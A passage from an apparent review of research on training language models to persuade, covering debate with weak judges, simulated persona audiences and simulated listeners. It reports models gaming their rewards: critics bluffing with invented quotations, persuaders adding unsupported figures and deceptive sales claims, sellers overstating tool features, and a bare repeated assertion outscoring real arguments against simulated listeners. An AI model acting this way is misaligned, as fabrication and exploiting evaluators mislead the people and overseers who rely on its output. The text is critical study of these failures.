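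They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic now routinely bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution and claiming that the persuader had misread the problem. The judge was easily swayed, even though it had the solution. Letting the persuader reply recovered much of the lost accuracy, although the replies were full of capital letters and accusations. Having a source is therefore not enough if the judge doesn't consult it. In the short-story debates, a program consulted the source for the judge.

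A further experiment tested whether the critic could learn to tell the truth persuasively. Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to reward the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. The critic learned this slowly, although the same model quickly learned to recognise wrong solutions when that was its only task. Recognising a wrong answer seems to be quite a different skill from convincing a weak judge that it is wrong.

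The critic may not need training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated debate training in 2026 with best-of-n selection on 28 programming, puzzle and formal-proof questions. On the programming questions, solutions selected for a weak judge's approval won more often but were correct less often. Adding a critic removed this effect, but also selecting the critic's best attacks made no further measurable difference. With so few questions, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that critics without debate training help only when they are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

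### Arguments too long to refute

A dishonest persuader can also win by splitting a claim into many smaller ones and hiding the flaw in one that is easy to state but very hard to disprove. For instance, it could make a simple arithmetic claim depend on whether some enormous number is prime. The opponent may know that something is wrong without being able to show where. Researchers call this the problem of *obfuscated arguments*.

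Theorists have proposed a version of debate to deal with this problem. One model, the prover, splits its claim into parts, and a second, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true. The prover then splits the part where it predicts the estimator is most mistaken, and the process repeats until a trusted checker can settle what remains. The estimator only has to give sensible probabilities, not find the flaw. Under certain assumptions, a prover with a false claim then loses on average.

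In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two Llama models to play this game on QuALITY questions. The estimator's penalty was the squared difference between its probability and the checker's verdict, and the prover earned reward for exposing the estimator's mistakes and for reaching correct answers. The models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into exchanges that carried no information, and did not learn to argue truthfully. Guan and Hou's explanation is that the theory assumes both players find nearly the best strategy, while training may never get them there. They may be right, but their models had only 1 billion parameters and were reasoning about stories several thousand words long, so I would expect them to struggle under almost any rules.

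### Questions with no text to check

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate without a hidden document or verified quotations. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, neither trained for persuasion, argued about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. The judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading the debate.

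People's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate, but did not change significantly with a lone persuader (51.3 to 48.8 percent). The debate group started about ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and 57.6 percent is not far above chance. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, a drop just short of statistical significance. Carro and colleagues also cite earlier work in which debate without hidden information did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

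This result is discouraging for a developer who wants to replace human judges with models. It also doesn't show what would have happened if the persuaders had trained to win, which might have improved the false side's case as much as the true side's.

### What ordinary argument training leaves out

In the successful experiments, one side defended a correct answer and the opponent knew as much as the persuader. The short-story debates also used quotations that a program had verified, and the mathematics debates needed a word limit and a judge able to follow the reasoning. Most training on persuasiveness rewards has none of these features. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, the prosecutor faced no defence lawyer. The listener in ToMAP raised objections, but it had no sources of its own and no rival case to present.

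It would be easy to make the Old Bailey game a direct test of this view by adding a defence lawyer who has the case file and a program that marks which quotations match it. A correct answer is harder to supply for a question such as whether to ban payday loans, but an opponent could still show that a statistic about borrowers losing their homes has no source.

Debate researchers measure whether the judge reaches the right verdict or the persuader gives the right answer. Both can improve while individual speeches get worse, as the bluffing critics showed, so neither measure is what a developer of argument writers needs. In the short-story training, the persuader argued both sides of every question, so it even practiced defending wrong answers. A developer who then used that model to write one-sided arguments would remove the opponent that was supposed to restrain it.

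## Training on simulated audiences of language-model personas

A product description or a candidate's speech has to persuade many different people with the same words. A single listener represents such an audience poorly, so some developers use a *simulated audience*. They have one language model read the text many times, each time as a different *persona*, a person described in the prompt.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University used simulated audiences to train models that competed for customers, votes and likes. They concluded that the models became less honest as they became more successful. The experiments support a weaker version of that conclusion.

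### From a biography to a reward

El and Zou took their 20 personas from *PRODIGy*, a dataset of film characters (Occhipinti, Tekiroğlu and Guerini, 2023). Occhipinti and her colleagues collected biographies from fan sites and Wikipedia, used an algorithm to pick out the main sentences, and edited these into the first person. A typical biography has eight short sentences. El and Zou's examples include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, who lives in Kansas and wants to get back to her aunt and uncle, and the actor from the comedy *Galaxy Quest* who is sick of his character's catchphrase. The dataset was built to help chatbots stay in character, so nobody chose the characters to represent shoppers or voters.

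GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then receives one persona's biography and two competing messages. It writes what the persona thinks of each message and chooses one. After all 20 personas have chosen, the persuader learns from the message with more votes, and an 11-to-9 win counts as much as a unanimous one.

The personas see only the two messages, without a product description or news article to compare them with, so like the juror in Wei and colleagues' trials, they cannot check claims. The prompt also tells each customer that they will buy one of the two products, so a pitch that would put real shoppers off buying can still win if the other pitch is no better.

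Majority voting also limits how much one unusual persona can influence training. In the therapy experiment by Williams and colleagues, each simulated user rated their own conversation, so the chatbot could learn to single out the few who rewarded harmful advice. El and Zou's persuader instead writes one message for everyone, so it gains little from a trick that works on only one persona in 20.

### Why developers use them

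The main attraction of simulated audiences is their low cost. El and Zou used 1,024 pairs of messages for each task, which required 20,480 persona judgments. In their later test with people, each participant made about 25 comparisons, so collecting as many judgments at that rate would take more than 800 paid participants. Each training run took an hour or two on one graphics processor.

Simulated audiences are also fast, so a company can compare drafts before showing any of them to the public. *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (2026) presents them as a tool for this purpose. Developers can also choose who is in the audience, for instance by adding more rural voters, without recruiting anyone.

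*Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) recommends model respondents to market researchers as a cheap source of ideas and a way to pilot studies, but not for estimating how common a belief is. A persona vote resembles that kind of estimate, since the reward depends on how many members of the simulated audience prefer a message.

### What El and Zou trained

The sales persuader wrote pitches for electronics listed on Amazon. The election persuader wrote speeches based on the biographies of real candidates for the US Congress, and the social media persuader wrote posts about news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. All three prompts included an instruction to stay faithful to the source.

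El and Zou trained two models, Qwen with 8 billion parameters and Llama with 8 billion, in two ways. The simpler one was rejection fine-tuning. The persuader wrote two messages for each item, along with its private reasoning, and training raised the probability of the winning message and the reasoning behind it:

loss on winners = −log p(winning message | source)

The second method, which they call *text feedback*, also trained the persuader to predict what the personas had written:

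loss with comments = loss on winners − sum of log p(comment | source, both messages)

The sum covers all 20 comments. El and Zou hoped the persuader would learn from the comments which parts of a pitch had worked, which it could not learn from a vote alone. The prompt for this exercise contained no biography, so the persuader learned what the audience tended to think rather than what Dorothy in particular would think.

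In both methods, the persuader trained once on a fixed set of winners, whereas in online reinforcement learning it would have written new drafts as it improved. Training only once limits how common a flaw can become. If 2 percent of drafts contain an invented figure and those drafts always win, about 4 percent of the winners will contain one, because each contest has only two entrants. Repeated rounds could push the share much higher. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning made a Qwen model of the same size more deceptive in bargaining, even though the training included a drift penalty and did not reward deception.

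### Gains and harms in the same runs

To measure harm, El and Zou had GPT-4o answer a yes-or-no question, or *probe*, about each message. The sales probe tested for claims that would probably count as unfair or deceptive under US consumer law. The "disinformation" probe tested whether a speech or post contained any number or quantitative claim missing from the source, so it would flag a correct figure that the persuader had added from memory and miss a lie with no number in it. The populism probe tested for phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken", and the last probe tested for encouragement of unsafe or illegal acts.

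The table shows how often the audience chose each trained persuader over its untrained version (50 percent means no gain) and the share of messages flagged before and after training.

| Task | Persuader | Trained on | Choices won | Deceptive claims (sales) or unsupported figures | Populism (elections) or unsafe encouragement (posts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | Winners | 50.1% | 0.91% → 1.43% | – |
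| Sales | Qwen | Winners and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% | – |
| Sales | Llama | Winners | 56.3% | 2.28% → 2.41% | – |
| Sales | Llama | Winners and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% | – |
| Elections | Qwen | Winners | 52.4% | 5.70% → 6.97% | 26.69% → 30.01% |
| Elections | Qwen | Winners and comments | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% | 26.69% → 29.87% |
| Elections | Llama | Winners | 54.2% | 5.08% → 6.41% | 23.02% → 24.45% |
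| Elections | Llama | Winners and comments | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Social media | Qwen | Winners | 55.4% | 1.66% → 3.97% | 1.60% → 1.69% |
| Social media | Qwen | Winners and comments | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% | 1.60% → 1.86% |
| Social media | Llama | Winners | 52.8% | 7.78% → 6.64% | 0.98% → 1.24% |
| Social media | Llama | Winners and comments | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

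The flagged share rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons, even though the models' prompts told them to be faithful. El and Zou give examples without specifying whether Llama or Qwen wrote them. For a case that fits a Garmin watch, the untrained persuader did not mention the material. The persuader trained on winners wrote "high-quality materials", and the one also trained on comments promised "soft and flexible silicone", which the product description never mentions. In a post about a bombing in Quetta, the persuader trained on comments put the death toll at 80, although the article had reported at least 78.

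Both exceptions are Llama's social media posts. Llama got more likes after training while adding fewer unsupported figures, so competing for an audience does not always make a model less accurate. Qwen's sales pitches also don't fit the idea of a bargain well, because flagged claims became more common but the pitches hardly sold any better.

Most of the increases are also small in absolute terms. The 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing reported in the paper's abstract is Llama's change from 2.28 to 2.60 percent, or about three more pitches in 1,024. El and Zou ran each probe three times and averaged the results. The three runs flagged 18, 26 and 26 pitches for the untrained Llama and 28, 26 and 26 for the trained version, so most of the apparent rise comes from the single low count of 18.

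The flagged pitches are also too few to explain why the trained Llama sold more. They made up 2.6 percent of the total, and even if they had won every vote, they would account for at most 1.3 points of the model's 5.9-point gain. The rest must have come from pitches that the probe did not flag.

El and Zou report a strong positive correlation between gains and harms in eight of ten cases. But each case is one model on one probe, so each correlation is based on at most three points (the untrained model and its two trained versions). So few points can easily line up by chance.

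People checked the probes on 100 examples, 20 for each probe. The sales probe missed two of the ten misleading pitches and wrongly flagged none of the ten honest ones. But ten honest pitches are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of 1 in 100, which alone could explain every flag on the untrained Qwen's pitches. The unsafe encouragement probe missed four of ten harmful posts.

### The pairings in the abstract

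The abstract presents each gain beside a harm, as if both came from the same model. This is true for social media, where the 7.5 percent rise in engagement, the 188.6 percent rise in disinformation and the 16.3 percent rise in harmful encouragement all came from Qwen trained on winners and comments.

For sales, the 6.3 percent gain and the 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing came from different models. Llama trained only on winners had the 6.3 percent gain, and its deceptive marketing rose 5.7 percent. Llama trained on comments as well had the 14 percent rise and a smaller gain in sales.

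For elections, the abstract combines results from two different models. The 4.9 percent gain in vote share came from Llama trained on winners and comments. The 22.3 percent rise in disinformation and the 12.5 percent rise in populism came from Qwen trained on winners alone, which gained only 2.4 points. Llama's disinformation rose 26.2 percent and its populism 8.5 percent, so pairing its gain with Qwen's harms understates the disinformation and overstates the populism. All the gains are percentage points above an even split, while the harms are percentage increases over the original rate, which makes the harms look much larger by comparison.

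### A test with human shoppers

El and Zou then recruited 40 people online to compare pitches for 49 products, with one pitch per product from an untrained model and one from a trained model. They report a simulated gain of 5.93 points for the trained model, which matches the gain for Llama trained on winners and comments. After two people were dropped for failing attention checks, the other 38 said which pitch would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's pitch 520 times out of 925, or 56.2 percent, almost exactly the simulated result.

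This is useful evidence that the gain was not confined to GPT-4o-mini. It is less precise than the reported p-value of 0.00016 suggests, because El and Zou treated all 925 choices as independent even though 19 people judged each product. If every judge had preferred the trained text for six products and the judges had split evenly on the others, the total would have been about the same.

The test measured preference, not accuracy. Participants did not have the original product information and were not asked whether they believed the claims. At the rate the probe found, only one or two of the trained model's 49 pitches would be deceptive. The result is therefore evidence that training made the sales text more appealing to readers, but it provides almost no evidence about how people respond to the model's false claims. El and Zou suggest that training on feedback from real users might reduce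 misconduct, since people can draw on outside knowledge and penalize fabrication.

There was no human test for the speeches or the posts, where the clearest increases in flagged content occurred.

### The same training with demographic profiles

To see how much their results depended on the film characters, El and Zou repeated the training with a different audience. Each persona now consisted of an age from 16 to 70, a sex, an education level, an income level, and a home in either the city or the countryside. A program chose each attribute at random, with every option equally likely. The resulting audience does not resemble a real population, in which income tends to rise with education, and some of the simulated voters in the congressional elections could have been 16, which is too young to vote.

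The gains held up well. Averaged over the two models, persuaders trained on winners and comments won 57.4 percent of choices in sales, 56.0 percent in elections and 55.8 percent on social media. The harms were less consistent. Deceptive sales claims and populist language rose in all four runs, but unsupported figures in speeches did not change on average. Unsupported figures in posts and unsafe encouragement each fell in three of the four runs. El and Zou conclude that the effect is real but depends on the audience and on what is measured. They suggest that populism and exaggeration appeal to almost anyone, while other harmful habits may appeal only to listeners with a worldview and a life story.

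Chance may also explain some of the difference. An untrained persuader's posts do not depend on the audience, so its error rate should be about the same in both experiments. Yet the share of posts with unsupported figures went from 1.66 percent in the first experiment to 2.70 percent in the second for untrained Qwen, and from 7.78 to 5.86 percent for untrained Llama. Qwen's rise to 4.79 percent after training, which appeared with both audiences, is well above either starting point and is probably the most reliable harm in the study. Llama's rate fell to 5.53 percent, which is close to its second starting point, so the fall may not reflect much improvement.

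Training on the audience's comments was of limited help. With the film characters, it added between 0.1 and 0.8 points to the average gain, depending on the task. El and Zou also trained GPT-4o-mini itself, so that the same model wrote the messages and played the audience. Training on comments then worsened its results for both sales and social media with the film characters. With the demographic profiles, it helped slightly in sales and hurt slightly on social media. OpenAI's system blocked training the model on election speeches. El and Zou warn that a simulated audience may prefer text in its own style, so a persuader could win by learning to write like GPT-4o-mini.

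### When the buyers really are models

El and Zou point out that language models could become the real audience. If people let AI assistants do their shopping, a model trained to persuade simulated customers will have been trained on the kind of customer it actually has to persuade.

*Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied a market of this kind without training any weights. Ten data tools competed on each of two platforms, Amazon and Instagram. A seller model rewrote each tool's description over several rounds. It was shown how often buyers had chosen every tool, and its only instruction was to get chosen more often. The buyers were Claude Code and Codex, two commercial coding assistants. Tang and colleagues had already run every tool on 360 questions per platform, so they knew whether each tool a buyer chose would have worked, which El and Zou could not measure.

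All five seller models claimed more and more features, including some their tools rarely delivered. With four of them, buyers still got their answers about as often as before. By the end, Amazon descriptions from the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, contained an average of 4.7 claims that contradicted the seller's own evidence, compared with at most 0.8 for the others. The descriptions became so alike that buyers started choosing by position in the list. Their success rate on Amazon fell from 89 percent to about 30 percent, roughly the same as picking at random.

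Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, also let models learn from an audience by changing their instructions rather than their weights. Two bidders competed for a contract from a GPT-4o client, then each revised its strategy. In a version that permitted deception, Qwen3-Max's win rate rose from 12 to 56 percent and its bids became more deceptive. But even without permission to deceive, at least 84 percent of single-message bids contained a falsehood before any revision.

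Both experiments suggest that the harms El and Zou reported do not depend on the training method they used. Feedback about what wins can be enough to produce these harms, although *Toolflation* shows that the results vary greatly with the choice of model.

### Working out the listener's personality

Zeng et al. also use simulation, but their persuader asks one person at a time for a donation to Save the Children and estimates the listener's personality from the conversation instead of receiving a biography.

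Zeng et al. started from 1,017 real conversations in which one person asked another to donate. The participants also completed surveys about their personality and values. They turned 32 of these attributes into a list of 81 numbers and trained a small network to predict the list from the latest exchange. The estimate changes after every turn, so the persuader can adapt when someone who starts out friendly grows doubtful.

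The persuader chooses among 27 strategies, such as a logical appeal or a question about the donation amount. A search program then finds a suitable sentence from the original conversations, and a language model writes one only if nothing fits. Reinforcement learning therefore trains the persuader's choice of strategy but not its wording. This leaves less room for fabrication than free writing does, but it also limits the system to one charity.

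A Mistral model plays the listener, and the reward combines three predictions:

reward = 0.4 × agreement to donate + 0.4 × amount donated − 0.2 × change of mind

The last term discourages the persuader from winning a promise that the listener will soon take back. This is sensible because a reward for agreement alone would count a polite "yes" as a success. El and Zou's vote has no equivalent term because voting ends when the persona chooses.

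In simulated conversations, persuaders with the personality estimate generally earned more reward than those without it, and the change-of-mind term reduced predicted reversals. But the predictions behind the reward are poor. They explained 15.5 percent of the variation in donations, 6.3 percent of the variation in changes of mind, and 1.5 percent of the variation in agreement, which Zeng et al. could not distinguish from zero. The evaluation used the same predictors and no human participants, so a persuader that had learned to exploit the predictors' errors would also appear to have improved.

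The listener is not always believable either. In the sample conversation that Zeng et al. print, the persuader asks how much the listener would like to give. The listener replies by asking whether $2 would "feel comfortable for you today" and adds that the money could feed five children for a month. The listener is now asking the persuader for a donation, but the system labels the reply as an offer to give.

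## Whether simulated audiences respond as people do

Training on simulated listeners is useful only if what persuades them also persuades people. El and Zou's test with shoppers was encouraging, since people preferred the trained pitches about as often as the personas did. But their training was brief, and a model trained for longer has more chances to find messages that work only on simulated listeners.

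### How training finds a listener's errors

A simulated listener's response to a message has two parts:

simulated belief shift = human belief shift + error

The reward is the sum of a message's effect on real people and the simulated audience's error, so raising either one increases the persuader's reward equally. Random errors tend to cancel out over many messages, but consistent errors remain, and training makes the messages that trigger them more common.

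Such an error can be almost impossible to detect beforehand. Suppose a simulation's scores for ordinary messages have a correlation of 0.85 with people's responses, and 1 percent of messages use a trick that has no effect on people but adds 3 points to the simulated score, where 1 point is the standard deviation of the human responses. Including those messages lowers the correlation only to 0.82, so most researchers would still trust the simulation. But with a drift penalty β of 0.5, the formula for the ideal persuader multiplies the odds of using the trick by e^6, or about 403. The trick's share of messages rises from 1 percent to 80 percent, and much of the measured gain would not appear in people's responses.

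A simulation can match people's average response to a message without matching how particular individuals change their minds or how a belief changes during a conversation. There is much better evidence that simulations match average responses than that they match the other two.

### Average effects

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported the best-known favourable result in a 2024 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They collected 70 survey experiments with 105,165 American participants and prompted GPT-4 to respond to the same materials the way a representative sample would. Across 476 experimental effects, its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real results, and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. The correlation stayed high for experiments that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended,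 so the model was not just recalling results.

Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, found something similar for a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts. The correlation for the older GPT-3.5 was 0.07.

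However, GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice the real ones, as Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary on the published version of the Hewitt study. This would matter little for training if GPT-4 overestimated every message's effect by the same factor. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the ideal persuader as halving β, and it leaves the advantages in GRPO unchanged.

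Predicting how different people will respond to the same message is harder than predicting its average effect. According to *The AI interviewer*, which reviews this work, Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments and recovered 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. For example, age and message interact when a message persuades older voters but annoys younger ones. A developer who chooses a simulated audience to resemble a particular group relies on the simulation to predict such differences.

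High correlations like these are weak evidence about what happens after training. Researchers wrote the experiments' messages to test ideas about people, and had no reason to look for wording that would fool GPT-4. The correlation therefore measures accuracy on ordinary messages, while training moves the persuader towards whatever scores highest, including messages that were rare or absent in the experiments. The figure of 0.85 also pools effects from 70 studies. Some of it may come from predicting which kinds of experiment produce large effects, which would not help a reward model choose between two similar drafts about the same watch.

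Using a simulation to rank messages that people have already written is less likely to exploit its errors, because nobody has optimised the messages against it. Such rankings can still do harm. Hewitt's team tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine, and Bickley warns that a model which refuses to write such posts could still help someone find the most effective ones.

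### Individual changes of mind

A sales pitch for the general public can succeed if the simulation correctly predicts the average reaction. A persuader that adapts to one listener, as ToMAP does, needs a simulation that reacts as that listener would. Models are much worse at simulating individuals than averages. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a study in which "digital twins", models set up to imitate particular people, did not reproduce those people's views.

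*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and human changes of opinion one person at a time. The researchers asked 391 people in the UK for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football, and weight-loss drugs. Each person read three Reddit comments on a topic and then gave their opinion again, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Six models then simulated each participant, given the person's demographic details, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and original opinion, and the same comments.

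When given people's real starting opinions, five of the six models showed no significant average bias. But a model can get the average right and still be wrong about most individuals. GPT-5-Mini had the smallest average bias, at 0.01 steps, but its predictions for individuals were off by an average of 0.82 steps. The most accurate model, Gemini 3 Flash, was off by an average of 0.64 steps.

When Pohl and colleagues had six models guess people's starting opinions from the rest of their profiles, all six failed. The models gave too few people strong views, and the final opinions they simulated then differed systematically from the human ones. Removing the demographic and personality details made no consistent difference. These results are a problem for simulated audiences built from biographies or demographic profiles, which leave out the starting opinion, the information that mattered most.

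Even when the models started with the right opinions, those opinions shifted differently from people's. People kept their original view more often than the models did, but those who changed it tended to move further. A reward based on average belief shift doesn't distinguish these patterns. Moving everyone by 10 points earns the same reward as moving a quarter of the audience by 40 and the rest not at all, though the messages that achieve the two results may be quite different.

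The models' rankings of which comments were most convincing had almost no correlation with those of the people they were imitating (between −0.04 and 0.02). This is partly because people disagreed with each other about the comments, so there was little shared human ranking to predict. The models were far more consistent, and tended to favour the same comments whichever person they were imitating. A persuader trained on their judgments would therefore be rewarded steadily for suiting the models' taste, which people don't share.

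Wording also affected simulated support for a basic income more than it affected people's support. Half the participants saw each topic as a statement in favour and half as a statement against. After the comments, people's support fell by similar amounts under the two wordings (0.43 and 0.36 steps). Gemini 3 Flash's simulated support fell by 0.54 steps when the statement was in favour and by only 0.05 when it was against.

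### Arguments whose results are known

ChangeMyView provides another test, because people who post an opinion there mark the replies that changed it. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* used 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's view. The study had eight models play the poster and label each reply, shown separately, as changing the poster's view or not.

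The best model, GPT-5.5, was right 59 percent of the time and the worst, GPT-4o-mini, 54 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Some of the errors were unavoidable, because the models' only information about the posters was what they had written, and an unmarked reply may have partly persuaded someone or led to a change of mind later in the thread. But a reward this noisy would often give the less persuasive of two arguments the higher score.

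The models also made different kinds of mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted 75 percent of the replies that had failed with the real poster, while GLM-4.7 rejected 62 percent of those that had succeeded. When the researchers asked Gemini to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer, it became much harder to persuade but no more accurate. It accepted only 17 percent of the failed replies but rejected 76 percent of the successful ones.

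Some of the models' errors were consistent enough for a persuader to learn. For the same increase in difference between a reply's wording and the original post's, the odds of persuading people rose by 15 percent and the odds of persuading models fell by 9 percent. Training a persuader on these models would therefore favor repeating the listener's words, even though people respond better to new wording. Purely emotional replies persuaded 42 percent of people but 24 percent of models on average, though only 1 percent of replies were of this kind.

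The models agreed with each other considerably more than any of them agreed with people. This weakens the common safeguard of testing a persuader on models not used in training. Han, Liu and You, Cheng and You, and Liu's team all ran such tests and treated success as a sign of general skill. If models share errors, a persuader that exploits those errors will also pass.

### Conversations with people and with their simulated counterparts

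*Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for persuasion tailored to individuals, provides the most favourable evidence on whole conversations. Five people described themselves and then debated a persuader model in 50 conversations. Simulated clients with the same self-descriptions debated the same persuader. A judge model rated the persuader's effect on the other party from 1 to 9. The ratings averaged 4.94 with people and 4.77 with simulated clients, and their correlation across matching conversations was 0.45.

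The averages are close, but at a correlation of 0.45, one rating accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other. As in the check on ToMAP, in which experts read transcripts, the ratings cover what clients wrote but not what the participants themselves believed afterwards.

Han, Du and colleagues also took real ChangeMyView discussions, removed the poster's last reply and had a simulated client write a new one. With the real reply, the judge scored a successful discussion higher than an unsuccessful one 96 percent of the time. With the simulated reply, it did so 67 percent of the time, or 61 percent if the client had no profile of the poster. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the simulated replies lost most of the information about whether the poster had been persuaded.

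### The path of belief within a conversation

A persuader trained on multi-turn conversations learns from the listener's reactions, so the order and timing of those reactions matter. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) built a platform called PersuasionTrace to record these reactions. After each message from GPT-5, American participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a claim, such as "Social media are making people stupid". The analysis covers 255 conversations, one per person.

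In the conversations the team sorted by how people's beliefs changed along the way, 44 people shifted by only 4 points on average. The other 40 shifted by 44 points on average, mostly early on, and then drifted part of the way back. Measuring belief only at the end would miss this drift.

The team then built a simulated listener around a *Bayesian network*, a set of linked beliefs in which a change in one alters the probability of others. Someone who comes to believe that short videos reduce attention spans, for example, will also become more likely to agree that social media make people stupid. The listener handles each message in three steps:

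1. A language model splits the message into separate claims. It estimates which beliefs each claim bears on, in which direction, and how far it relies on logic, emotion or authority.
2. A fixed rule turns each claim into a small push on those beliefs. The push is larger if the claim is relevant and uses the kind of appeal to which this listener is susceptible.
3. A language model writes a reply that fits the new beliefs.

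The team compared this listener with a plainly prompted model and with a model that was given a description of the network in its prompt but did the updating itself.

| Measure | Bayesian network | Plain prompt | Prompt describing the network | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness, from 0 to 100 | 81.3 | 64.7 | 64.2 | 80.0 |
| Error in reproducing a person's beliefs | 0.143 | 0.145 | 0.145 | 0.151 |
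| Difference between arguing for and against | 0.077 | 0.154 | 0.236 | – |
| Extra movement from bare repetition | −0.069 | +0.076 | +0.098 | – |

GPT-5.4 assigned the human-likeness scores after reading 50 conversations of each kind. The scores show that the network's behaviour looks human to a language model. Because models share errors about persuasion, this is weaker evidence than a comparison with real changes in people's beliefs.

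The second row shows that comparison, and the differences are tiny. It covers only one claim and 76 participants, and Moore, Goodman and colleagues treat it as a pilot. The "People" figure is the error from using one person's beliefs to predict those of another who started out with similar ones. All three simulations have a lower error, but this doesn't mean they respond more like humans than real people do. A listener that always gave the average response would also have a lower error, because another person's response differs from the average in its own way.

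The remaining rows matter more for training. The third measures whether a listener is easier to persuade in one direction than the other. The model with the network in its prompt went from 0.01 to 0.93 when GPT-5 argued that felons should regain the right to vote, but stayed at 0.99 when GPT-5 argued against it. A listener that never moves also provides no training signal, because every draft in a group gets the same score and so has an advantage of zero.

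For the last row, the team replaced GPT-5 with a program that wrote the same sentence every turn, either "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false", followed by the claim. The program moved both prompted listeners further than GPT-5 did. In one conversation about internet censorship, GPT-5's arguments moved a listener from 0.027 to 0.030, while the repeated sentence moved it from 0.027 to 0.92. The team also ranked the program against five leading models by how far each moved the listener in the intended direction. The program came second with the plain listener, first with the listener that had the network in its prompt, and last with the Bayesian network.

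This is a real example of the trick in the invented calculation above, because a persuader rewarded by either prompted listener could score higher by not arguing at all. Nobody has tested the program on people, but it would be surprising if they found it more persuasive than GPT-5.

The Bayesian network probably resists repetition because its designers gave it a rule that weighs logic, emotion and authority, and a bare assertion contains little of any of them. The rule doesn't check whether a claim is true, so an invented statistic could count as a logical appeal. One of the network's three types of listener is susceptible only to authority, but appeals to authority were associated with less persuasion in both the human data and 750 debates from an earlier study. A persuader trained on the network might therefore learn to cite experts too often.

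Simulated beliefs can also go wrong gradually. Pohl and colleagues warn that because models only produce realistic changes from realistic starting points, an error in one round gives the next a worse start, a problem they call *simulation drift*. They did not measure this over several rounds, but the warning applies to most of the training described so far, in which the simulated listener starts the third turn with a belief it produced itself.

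A simulated listener can also be too rational. In the policy game of Moore, Cooper and colleagues, when real people chose by their own preferences, o3 persuaded them 66 percent of the time and human persuaders 45 percent. Both would have succeeded far less often with the rational program, given the same information. A persuader trained on that program would learn to find out which facts the listener lacks, which may be a good habit but wouldn't be the best way to persuade these people.

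### Listeners that follow equations

*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, the Princeton paper by Cheng, Shen, Griffiths and Henderson that supplied the Old Bailey data, takes the rule for changing beliefs from cognitive science and economics. One of its rules, Grether's α–β model, is easiest to read in odds:

new odds of guilt = (old odds)^α × (strength of evidence)^β

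The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely that evidence is if the defendant is guilty than if innocent. (This β is unrelated to the penalty for drift.) With α and β both equal to 1, the rule is Bayes' theorem. Suppose a juror starts at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4, and hears evidence of strength 4.

| Kind of juror | α | β | New probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 1 | 1 | 50% |
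| Gives too little weight to the evidence | 1 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Gives too little weight to the starting belief | 0.5 | 1 | 67% |

Under another rule, *affine distortion*, the juror moves only part of the way to the Bayesian answer. If the juror moves halfway, they end at 35 percent.

Large models could follow such rules fairly well from a prompt, but small ones could not, so the Princeton team trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The reward was 1 minus the distance between the model's stated belief and the equation's answer. Training reduced the error by an average of 26.5 percent when the equation's parameters were outside the training range. This shows that the models learned to follow equations, but not whether a given equation describes a given person.

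The team tested this with real verdicts from 446 Old Bailey sessions covering 56,623 cases. They estimated α and β for each session's judge from the verdicts, then gave those values to a model. The stronger models matched the real verdicts roughly 5 to 9 percent more often with these values than with a persona description of the judge. The comparison favored the values, since they were estimated from verdicts in the same sessions.

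The team also trained some persuaders against Bayesian listeners only and others against a mixture of listener types. Those trained on the mixture achieved 2.5 to 12 percent more belief change, even with GPT-5-mini as the listener. Example speeches suggest that they learned to stress causal links, anticipate objections and use weak evidence more carefully. Variety probably helps because a trick that works on one type of listener may fail on another. It would not help if every listener made the same error, such as accepting invented evidence.

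### No test yet from improved listener to people

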